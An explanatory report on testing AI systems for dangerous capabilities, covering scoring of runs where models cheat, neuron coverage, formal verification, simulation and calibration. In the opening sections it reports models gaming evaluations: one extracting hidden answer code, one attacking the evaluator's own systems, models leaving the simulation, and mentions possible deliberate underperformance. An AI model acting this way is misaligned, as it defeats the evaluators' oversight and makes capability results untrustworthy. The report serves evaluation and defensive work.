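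Another check is to make the task impossible to complete honestly. NIST describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability in its own tests, so an evaluator can't infer how often a model will cheat from its general ability. For the network attack, the evaluator could close every known route to the file. If the model still succeeded, it would have either cheated or found a route the evaluator had missed. Such a test needs especially good containment. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

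### How to score a run with cheating

Once evaluators find cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, faced this decision in June 2026 when estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

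| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same for both. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed an honest attempt, while counting it as success assumes that the shortcut took as much skill as the task. Excluding the runs with cheating avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

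METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

The same choice could decide whether a model meets the earlier requirement that it copy the protected file in no more than 2% of runs. Suppose that in 100 runs the model succeeds once by attacking the network, succeeds nine times by cheating and fails 90 times. It meets the requirement if cheating counts as failure (a success rate of 1%) or if the evaluator leaves those nine runs out (1.1%), but misses the requirement if cheating counts as success (10%).

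The requirement covers only successes from attacking the network, which favours the 1% figure. But in a hacking test, some cheating is evidence of a dangerous capability. A model that breaks into the evaluator's scoring server has attacked a real computer, though not the intended target. The best response is to close the loophole, repeat the affected runs and report the original cheating separately. If there is no time, the evaluator should at least use a scoring rule chosen before the first run and show how much the result depends on that rule.

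### When the answer requires a human experiment

To determine whether a model makes novices more able to do harm, an evaluator needs to measure how much more they achieve with the model than without it. This requires an experiment with people, similar in design to an A/B test. Checking the model's output can't settle the question, even if experts grade the answers, because a correct answer may not help someone who doesn't know what to ask or how to act on the reply.

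Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, carried out a randomised trial in a biology laboratory. They divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one that could use only the internet and one that could also use language models. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks whose underlying skills have both legitimate and harmful uses. Assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

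In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They estimated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

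Other results favoured the language models. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the group using language models completed the step. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that this group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

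The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, so the trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. Participants had just four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

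An evaluator could run a similar experiment on the simulated network, but it would need many people. If 5% of novices succeeded alone and 10% with a model, each group would need about 430 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total would be more than five times the number of people Hong and colleagues had. Such an experiment may be unnecessary for a model that can complete the attack given only a goal and no human help, because a novice who can obtain the same model and harness has little left to do.

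## Measuring how much has been tested

Testers have to decide when they have run enough tests. For ordinary software, they often use test coverage, the share of a defined set of items that the tests have exercised. This works well because a tool can count a program's parts.

### Statements and branches

Suppose a car runs this short program whenever its pedestrian detector finds someone:

```
warning = off
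if distance < 40:
    warning = on
send(warning)
```

A test with a distance of 20 metres runs all four statements (individual instructions), so statement coverage is 100%. The "if" has two possible outcomes, or branches, and the test takes only one, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a second test at 60 metres raises branch coverage to 100%. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed 40 where the specification called for 50, because neither uses a distance between 40 and 50. Full coverage therefore doesn't show that a program is correct.

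Low coverage is more informative. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails only when its input is one particular number. If the input is a 32-bit number, a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting it. But a coverage report would show that no test had run the faulty statement, and the tester could then write one that did.

Coverage can also serve as a completion criterion in the test plan, such as "the tests have taken every branch". According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, a measure used this way must never fall when someone adds a test, must not depend on the order of the tests, and must have a known maximum so that the tester can tell when to stop. Statement and branch coverage meet these conditions, but Kim and colleagues consider 100% coverage impractical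 in ordinary software because some goals are impossible to reach and others aren't worth the effort.

### Six measures for neural networks

Statement coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, since almost the same code runs for every input. The activity of the network's neurons, the small computing units that make up its layers, does vary with the input. Each neuron calculates an activation value and passes it on to the next layer. In the paper that introduced neuron coverage, Pei and colleagues found that a single random input gave 100% code coverage but less than 10% neuron coverage for most of the systems they tested.

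Three years later, ISO/IEC included neuron coverage and five related measures in TR 29119-11. All of them can take the same form:

coverage = C/N × 100%

N is the number of neurons (or pairs of neurons) in the network, and C is the number that meet some condition during the tests. Suppose a tiny network has two layers, with neurons 1 and 2 in the first and neurons 3 and 4 in the second. Two tests produce these activation values:

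| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Test B | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

ISO/IEC treat a neuron as activated if its value exceeds zero. Suppose that, in a four-neuron network, test A activates neurons 1 and 2, and test B activates neurons 2 and 3. Together they activate three of the four neurons, so neuron coverage is 75%.

| Measure | What C counts | Result in the example |
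|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons with a value above 0 in at least one test | 3/4 = 75% |
| Threshold coverage | Neurons with a value above a chosen threshold between 0 and 1 (here 0.7) in at least one test | 2/4 = 50% |
| Sign-change coverage | Neurons with a positive value in one test and a negative or zero value in another | 2/4 = 50% |
| Value-change coverage | Neurons whose value differs between two tests by more than a chosen amount (here 0.3) | 3/4 = 75% |
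| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs in adjacent layers where a sign change in the first neuron changes the sign of the second and of no other neuron in that layer | 1/4 = 25% |
| Layer coverage | Neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer (here *k* = 1) in at least one test | 3/4 = 75% |

The free preview of TR 29119-11 defines only four of these measures. It gives only headings for value-change and layer coverage, so the table's entry for value change is based on the name. The entry for layer coverage uses the definition of top-*k* neuron coverage from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

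Definitions of sign-sign coverage differ. ISO/IEC define only the level at which every neuron meets the condition, while *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) gives coverage as a percentage of pairs, as in the table. The ISO/IEC condition requires the other neurons in the second layer to keep their signs, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, require this of the other neurons in the first layer. The example meets both conditions, but on a real network two tools could report different figures for sign-sign coverage.

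### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Pei and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide a search for errors. Their program altered an image step by step until networks trained for the same job gave different outputs, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier images had left inactive. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network steered correctly on one image but towards a guard rail on a slightly darker version.

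The errors were real, but coverage may have added little to the search for disagreement that found them. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes this argument about earlier results in general. Pei and colleagues had themselves warned that high neuron coverage alone might not produce many errors.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the link directly. They took two standard algorithms that alter images to fool a network and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across the neurons, which tends to raise coverage. They varied the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. They then compared each suite's coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network.

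Eight networks, two algorithms and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Most were weak, 33 were negative, and only two, both for the same network, were strongly positive. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% with the term at its highest strength. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher.

This is good evidence against making neuron coverage a goal in itself, but weaker evidence that coverage has no value, because the extra term may have diverted the algorithms from fooling the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues also counted only deliberate attacks as defects, whereas a carmaker cares just as much about people its detector misses in ordinary photographs.

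*NPC* (2022) reports a more favourable result, with neuron coverage rising as more ordinary images that the network misclassified were added. But new images can raise coverage whether or not the network gets them right, so this result alone does not show that coverage responds to errors.

There is also reason to expect a weak link. According to *NCCR* (2025), images with the same label activate similar neurons, so raising coverage blindly makes little sense. A thousand photographs of people at dusk might reveal the pedestrian detector's most dangerous weakness but add little coverage, perhaps less than photographs of furniture that reveal nothing about road safety.

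*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) counts an altered image as a bug only if it both worsens the detector's performance and raises coverage. This definition may help a search for unfamiliar behaviour, but it leaves out failures that don't raise coverage, and a carmaker needs to know about every missed person.

### Coverage in language models

Ren and colleagues studied seven coverage measures on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They fed each model 5,000 texts that it had classified correctly, then added slightly altered texts, either ones the model still classified correctly or ones it now got wrong. If coverage responds to errors, the misclassified texts should raise it more.

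Averaged over all models and measures, the errors raised coverage by only about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless changes did. For example, one measure counts neurons that exceed the highest value they reached on the training data. In models that generate text one word at a time, as chatbots do, this measure rose by 21.8 percentage points with the harmless changes and by 22.6 with the errors.

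Coverage was better at identifying varied test suites. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, it correctly ranked the original texts above suites made by repeatedly altering a small subset of them. However, Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption that the larger original set always deserves the higher rank. Working with images, they showed that 100 well-chosen examples could keep most of the variety of the full set.

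Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for errors, keeping altered texts that raised coverage as starting points for further changes:

| How the search chose texts to alter further | Errors per 10,000 generated texts |
|---|---|
| At random | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Three coverage measures together | 2,045 |

Searching with neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors than the random search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using the three measures together found 29% more errors, so coverage can help find errors even if it is a poor guide to when to stop searching. Sign-sign coverage was not tried because it requires comparing every test with every other, which would have taken too much computation. With 5,000 tests, there are about 12.5 million pairs to compare.

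The more serious problem is that neuron coverage doesn't measure whether a model has a dangerous capability. On the original 5,000 texts, Llama-2's average neuron coverage was 96.6% at a threshold of 0.25 and 37.1% at 0.75, and an evaluator could report either figure for the same tests. Those tests had the model classify news stories, film reviews and pairs of sentences, so even 96.6% coverage doesn't show whether it can attack a computer network. Testers of an ordinary program can identify the statements that never ran, but nobody can identify the neurons that such an attack would need.

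*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) suggests a better use for these measures. It reports that neuron coverage differs significantly between normal and malicious queries, and uses this difference to detect jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards) as they happen. A provider could use such a detector as an alarm, but an outside evaluator may not be able to calculate neuron coverage, because it requires access to the model's internals.

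### What TS 42119-2 keeps

The final draft of TS 42119-2 has one heading for "common test coverage measures" and another for "specialist test coverage measures". Together the two sections take up about two pages. The contents list doesn't show which of the six neural-network measures ISO/IEC kept. The common measures probably come from 29119-4, the standard on test design techniques, and the specialist ones probably include at least some of the six.

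The 2020 report has a separate heading on the effectiveness of its neural-network measures, but the 2025 draft regrettably has none. ISO/IEC may discuss the subject under another heading. If they don't, a tester could reasonably assume that a measure in a published specification is good at finding faults, which the evidence doesn't support. Testers who haven't read the full text are safest citing the 2020 report for the definition of neuron coverage and stating the threshold.

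### Covering attacks instead of neurons

Developers can measure test coverage without looking inside a model. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend combining measures based on a network's structure with measures independent of it. They also point out that structural measures can take a lot of resources to use when developers keep retraining the model. A list of attacks, by contrast, stays the same from one version to the next.

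For the network attack, the evaluator could count at least four kinds of item:

| Item | Example | When a test covers it | What full coverage can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack step | Using stolen credentials to enter the file server | The model has a real chance to take the step | Whether the model can link the steps together |
| Threat scenario | A criminal runs the model in a harness of their own | The run reproduces that attacker's tools, access and budget | Attackers nobody thought of |
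| Tool combination | A network scanner with a password cracker | The run supplies both tools | Tools that appear after the test |
| Topic | Stealing passwords | The model answers a question about it | Whether the model can act on its answer |

Topics are the easiest to cover but the least useful here, because the task is to carry out an attack, not describe one. The number of tool combinations grows quickly, though pairwise testing reduces how many need to be tested. Attack steps and threat scenarios fit the task best, because they show where an attack fails and which attackers the test represents.

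The test plan already contains a diagram with five states, from outside the network to possession of the file, connected by four steps. Suppose that in 100 full runs the model often breaks into a machine and sometimes finds credentials, but never enters the file server. These runs have covered three of the four steps, or 75%, because the model never had a chance to try the last one. When a weak model leaves later steps untested, the evaluator might wrongly conclude that it can't do them. The plan's extra runs start from each later state, so they test these steps even when the model fails the earlier ones.

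A run in which the harness failed before a step doesn't count as covering that step. The evaluator should set a minimum number of valid runs for each step.

### What the list leaves out

Suppose an evaluator lists 20 threat scenarios and tests them all, for 100% coverage. A colleague then thinks of five more. Coverage drops to 80%, although the tests and the model have not changed. The percentage measures how much of the list was tested, so it depends on which scenarios someone chose to include. An evaluator could raise it by deleting untested scenarios.

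Statement coverage has a milder form of this weakness. If a programmer forgets to check a password, the program contains no statement for the check, so full coverage won't reveal that it is missing. The weakness is milder because the code determines how many statements there are to cover, while nothing similar determines how many ways there are to attack a network.

The diagram of states has gaps too. A model might exploit a flaw in the file server directly and never need credentials, or it might leave the simulation, as models did in AISI's tests. Whoever reads the transcripts should note every route that doesn't fit the diagram and add it for the next round. If new routes keep turning up, the diagram is probably far from complete.

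The evaluator can also estimate how many scenarios are missing by asking two teams to list them separately. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios and the other 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 scenarios, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the scenarios that exist, the total is 15/0.6 = 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two would be missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams work independently. Security specialists who have read the same reports of past attacks will overlook some of the same scenarios, which makes the estimate too low.

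An incomplete list is still useful because it shows which known attacks nobody has tested and lets outsiders point out missing ones. With a fixed list, coverage also meets the conditions that Kim and colleagues set. Adding a test can't lower coverage, the order of the tests doesn't affect it, and it can't exceed 100%. The evaluator can therefore use coverage as a completion criterion and compare two versions of a model on the same items.

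To measure coverage, the evaluator should fix the list of items to test before the first run and report coverage of that original list, even if the list later grows. Items that turn out to be impossible to test, such as a scenario that needs equipment the simulation lacks, should stay on the list as untested, with the reason next to them. A result of "18 of 20 scenarios, with the two untested ones named below" is more useful to a reader than 100% of a list that the evaluator has shortened to 18 without saying so.

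## Formal proof, simulation and calibration

Even a test suite that covers every item on its list includes only a few of the inputs a system could receive. Part 3 of the 42119 series describes three other ways to gather evidence, which ISO/IEC call V&V analysis. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a statement holds for every input in a defined set. Simulation places the system in an artificial environment. Evaluation consists of measurements and comparisons, such as comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy.

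The details below come from the July 2025 first final draft of Part 3. Some may be out of date, because the second final draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) entered the approval stage on 6 February 2026.

### Why testing needs a complement

In the draft, ISO/IEC write that V&V analysis "complements but does not involve testing". Their argument starts from the difficulty of testing AI systems, whose surroundings can change after the test. For example, developers have tested driverless cars mostly among human drivers, and it is hard to know what result to expect once most other cars are driverless too. Slight changes to an input can also make a model unstable, and some systems change after release through updates or new data. Formal methods can help where nobody can test every case, and V&V analysis can also suggest new test cases.

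Analysis and testing are less distinct than the quotation suggests. ISO/IEC list "user acceptance testing" as an example of evaluation and "bias and fairness testing" as an objective of formal methods. The network attack is a test under 29119-2 and could also count as a simulation under Part 3. An evaluator who claims conformity with TS 42119-2 should keep full test records of the attack, whether they call it a test or a simulation.

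### A proof for one neuron

A classifier is locally robust at an input if no input within a given distance changes its output class. For an image x and a distance ε, the classifier f has to satisfy:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x

Testing can't establish this even for small images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

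A proof covers all the allowed changes to an image at once. Suppose a network consists of a single neuron that calculates y = 2a − b from two input values, a and b, and reports a person whenever y is positive. In the original image, a is 1.0 and b is 0.5, and each may change by up to 0.1. y is smallest when a is lowest and b is highest, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. Its largest value is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. Since y stays positive, the network reports a person for every allowed change, so it is locally robust at this image.

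Ranges become less exact as they pass through more layers. Suppose a second neuron calculates z = y − a − 0.15, and the sign of z decides the answer. Substituting 2a − b for y gives z = a − b − 0.15, which lies between 0.15 and 0.55, so the class still can't change. But a verifier that keeps only the ranges of y and a combines the lowest y with the highest a, although these never occur together. It gets a lower limit of 1.2 − 1.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 and can't complete the proof. If it splits the range of a at 1.0 and checks each half separately, the lower limits become 0.05 and 0.15, and the proof succeeds. The computation grows quickly with repeated splitting, however, because cutting every piece in half 20 times produces more than a million pieces.

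Calculating with ranges is a simple form of abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with coarser descriptions. ISO/IEC call such methods sound but potentially incomplete. A sound method is right whenever it reports that a property holds, and a complete method reports every property that does hold. The draft also defines soundness more loosely, as correctly identifying all valid behaviours. That definition is closer to completeness, and the committee should remove it.

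Solver-based methods turn the network and the property into equations and inequalities, then search for a violation. For the single neuron, the solver looks for permitted values of a and b that make 2a − b zero or negative. None exist, so the property holds. If the solver had found some, the tester could run them as a counterexample. ISO/IEC consider these methods more precise than abstract interpretation but harder to scale. Verifying deep neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

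When a solver can't prove or disprove a property, ISO/IEC suggest strengthening the conditions on the inputs, the outputs or both. A stronger input condition covers fewer inputs. A carmaker that fails to prove its detector robust to dimming of up to 20% might succeed for up to 10%, but this is a weaker result, so its report should state the final range.

Local robustness also differs from correctness. A detector that reports a person in every image is perfectly robust. If a detector misses a man in the original photograph, a proof of local robustness guarantees that it also misses him in all the neighbouring images.

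### The 24029 series

The 24029 series addresses the robustness of neural networks. 24029-2 covers formal methods, and the unpublished 24029-3 covers statistical methods. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026) is the British edition of the enquiry draft, dated 2 February 2026.

In a December copy of that draft, ISO/IEC (2025) explain that formal methods can show that a network keeps its performance when conditions vary locally, while statistical methods can explore a wider range of conditions. If the pedestrian detector doesn't fail on any of 1,000 randomly altered photographs, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A proof would rule out every failure within the range it covers, but that range is usually small.

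The draft of 24029-3 contains many requirements worded with "shall". Developers have to define robustness thresholds and justify them in writing. They also have to measure the effect of each disturbance separately, whenever possible, and then test meaningful combinations. Suppose the detector finds 99% of adults in clear daylight, 97% at dusk and 97% in rain (invented figures). The two drops add up to 4 percentage points, but the detector might find only 85% of adults in rain at dusk. Separate tests would not reveal this 14-point drop.

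ISO/IEC also distinguish robustness inside and outside a system's intended domain. In their example, background noise is an in-domain problem for a system that recognises the German spoken in Germany, while Austrian German is outside its domain. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, so the evaluator has to define its domain, perhaps as the kinds of company network that the simulation represents.

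### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

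The table shows its results on five of the problem sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | From a single pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
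| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. Large networks can be manageable when few inputs vary or the permitted changes are tiny. In one set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The transformers caused more trouble than VGGNet16 even though they are far smaller and their designers had made them shallower and narrower than usual to make verification more feasible. This difficulty is relevant to language models, which are also transformers.

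Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the people who proposed these problems had already removed most cases with a known counterexample, so a faulty tool that declared every network robust could get the same score. Ladner and colleagues recorded ten incorrect or unsupported answers from ACT on other problems. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one such answer. A proof is therefore only as reliable as the verifier that produced it, and the organisers hope to eventually require proofs of robustness that other software can check.

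Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a result very close to the boundary between two classes can change with the hardware or the order of the calculations. A carmaker should therefore repeat the check for the chip that will go into the car.

The set closest to the pedestrian detector uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property holds if at least one box still finds the object after small changes to the image. The winner solved 66 of 72 problems. A car camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has more than 700 times as many pixels as these test images, so a carmaker can't assume the same proofs would work for its own detector.

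Developers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier, but the network may become less useful. In one example from Ladner and colleagues, such a network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0% of all images. When each pixel value could change four times as much, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5% for a network of the same design, and both pairs of results are too low for a carmaker to accept.

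### Two obstacles for general-purpose models

A language model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, but it is about 50 times the size of VGGNet16 and more than 90,000 times the size of the competition's transformers. The number of possible inputs is an even greater problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that, in the worst case, a sound verifier without access to the model's internals would have to try every one. Proofs become practical only if a rule can describe the inputs compactly, such as "all prompts that consist of a name and a date".

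Knowing how a network works can make a proof of its accuracy much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) covers tiny transformers that pick the largest number from a list. For lists of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. A proof based on the network's structure took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of about 88%. However, the guarantee was higher for lists of five numbers, at about 94%, and the task was far simpler than those language models perform.

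*Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* (2023) roughly estimates that verifying a language model would take 10¹² to 10¹³ lines of proof code, and calls this a wild extrapolation. The largest existing projects had little more than a million lines. AI may since have reduced the labour, though it doesn't reduce the number of prompts. Two researchers with an AI coding assistant took two months to build Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, and the organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect.

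The other obstacle, which unlimited computing power would not remove, is that a verifier needs an exact statement of what must not happen. For an image classifier, this can be "the class changes". The network attack has no equivalent, because a command that copies a file may be theft or a nightly backup, depending on who authorised it, and neither the command nor the model's weights contain that fact. "The model never outputs the random string in the protected file" is exact, but it covers only one file in one simulation, and a model that output the string in reverse would satisfy it.

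One genuine success shows that the model can carry out the attack, so the evaluator needs a formal proof only to conclude that it can't do so in any configuration. That proof would have to cover every prompt, every harness and every possible response from the network.

### Proofs about the parts around the model

Verification can still be useful for smaller components, such as the rules that decide which machines may connect to each other. Suppose a company runs a language model on an office computer and wants to prove that the model can't reach the file server. The access rules block a direct connection between the two machines, but they let the office computer connect to a print server, which may connect to the file server.

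Model checking, another of the formal methods in the draft, suits this problem. The checker explores every state that the rules allow and looks for a path to a forbidden one. Here it finds the route through the print server and returns that route as a counterexample. Once the company blocks the connection from the print server to the file server, the checker can prove that no path remains. The proof holds whatever commands the language model sends, so nobody has to verify the model itself.

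Large networks can still have too many states for a checker to explore. If an attacker either controls each machine or doesn't, 20 machines have about a million possible states and 100 have about 10³⁰. ISO/IEC call this state-space explosion and list techniques to reduce it, such as treating states that behave alike as one.

More seriously, the proof covers only the rules. A flaw in the firewall's software could allow a connection that the rules forbid, and OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a model that can find unknown flaws. The access rules also protect only the company that uses them. The proof belongs with the system tests of a deployed product, and it can't lower an estimate of what the model could do elsewhere.

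Filters are another candidate for verification. The researchers who supplied the competition's sentence classifiers suggest using verified models to screen requests before they reach a larger model. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the sentence and its rewordings. Of the 1,080 properties, 418 held and 662 failed. Some of the failures may not matter, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. But a proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box, and people who want to get past a filter will look for those.

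### Does the case for simulation carry over?

ISO/IEC discuss simulation mainly for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, such as a driverless car or a surgical robot. They describe such an AI system as combining data from its surroundings with its internal state, making decisions in context and adapting its actions. A language model in a harness does much the same when it scans a network, chooses a command and changes its plan after a failed login. ISO/IEC add that the benefits of simulation apply to any AI system, so the draft does not rule out simulating a company network.

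The draft has a separate clause on criteria for using simulation, preceded by a list of seven needs that simulation helps to meet. The table applies these to the network attack.

| Need | Reason for a driverless car | For the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Early trials on real roads are dangerous | Applies if the simulation is properly contained |
| Efficiency | Developers get results quickly | Applies, since many copies can run at once, though long runs are costly |
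| Coverage | Rare and hostile situations are hard to arrange on roads | Applies to known attack routes |
| Adaptability | Changing the surroundings reveals a system that works in only one setting | Applies: the evaluator can change the machines, passwords and flaws |
| Unbiasedness | Varied surroundings can reduce bias in the results | Weak: whoever chooses the flaws also sets the difficulty |
| Prioritised failures | Developers can create hostile conditions and test those first | Reversed: the model is the attacker, so the evaluator should give priority to realistic defences |
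| Black-box interaction | The simulator works even when some components are unavailable | Applies: an outside evaluator may not have the model's weights |

Most of the list also applies to simulated networks, which have an advantage over driving simulators. A driving simulator has to imitate light, tyres and rain, but a simulated network can run the same operating system and server software as a real company, so a password attack can be tested on the real login program. The draft's abbreviations include "hardware in the loop", which means connecting real equipment to a simulation. An evaluator could connect a real firewall to the simulated network in this way.

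People's behavior is harder to reproduce. In a real company, employees leave passwords in odd places, and an administrator may notice a strange login at night and disconnect the machine. A simulation without staff who respond probably makes attacks look easier than they are, but leaving out the old accounts and careless habits of a real office may make them look harder. Since the simulation alone can't show which error is larger, the evaluator could ask several human specialists to attack both the simulated network and a real one whose owner has agreed, then compare their success rates.

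The two cases also differ in what follows the simulation. ISO/IEC recommend simulation for the "initial rounds of validation", after which a carmaker tests the car on a track and then on a road. An evaluator will seldom let a model attack a working company, so the simulation is often the only round. It then has to support a stronger conclusion than the draft requires, so comparing it with a real network matters more than a similar check would for a car.

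### Calibration

For evaluation, the draft refers mainly to TS 25058 and adds further methods, including some that show which parts of an input influenced an output. One annex covers benchmarking, and another covers calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. If a well-calibrated pedestrian detector reports 100 people with a confidence of 0.9 each, about 90 of those detections should be correct.

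The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions about network security and gives a confidence for each:

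| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| **100** | | | | **ECE = 0.11** |

The model is too confident in both groups, by an average of 11 percentage points. Part of this gap may be due to chance, because accuracy in each group varies from sample to sample. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.04 on average in a test this small. The result also depends on how the tester forms the groups, so the report should describe them.

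ISO/IEC define a "calibration measure" differently, as the ratio of confidence to accuracy. A single overall ratio can miss errors that ECE detects. Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.7. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.75, so the ratio is 1, the value for perfect calibration, but the ECE is 0.10.

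Neither number measures danger. A model that succeeds in 1% of attacks and one that succeeds in 99% both have an ECE of zero if each always predicts its own success rate. Better calibration could make an attacker more effective. Many networks lock an account after several failed logins, and a model that assigns low probabilities to doubtful guesses can save its attempts for the likely ones.

The evaluator can still use calibration by asking the model before each run how likely it is to copy the file. If the model's forecasts have matched its results on many similar tasks, they may help the evaluator decide which configurations to run most often. They can't replace the runs, since a model that deliberately underperforms could also give low forecasts and would then look well calibrated.

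The other use is to check an AI reviewer that searches transcripts for cheating. Suppose specialists read 50 transcripts that the reviewer marked as honest with a confidence of 0.95 and find cheating in ten. The reviewer's accuracy in that group is 0.80, so the evaluator should have people read more of those transcripts before counting the successes.

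## Benchmarks, red teaming and repeated trials on generative models

Nobody can yet prove what a large language model will do, so evaluators run it many times and count the results. ISO/IEC intend Part 8 of the 42119 series to standardise this testing for systems that generate text. Part 8 exists only as a working-group draft, so the details below come from the published scope and the proposal, and may change.

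### What Part 8 is meant to do

ISO/IEC's proposal *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* covers "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, in which someone types a request and the system replies in text. The uses it lists include chatbots, summaries and code generation, and the risks include invented facts, toxic text, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. The proposal treats safety as part of quality, unlike the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059.

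Singapore proposed Part 8 to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint statement by the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, traces Part 8 to earlier Singaporean work, including a starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

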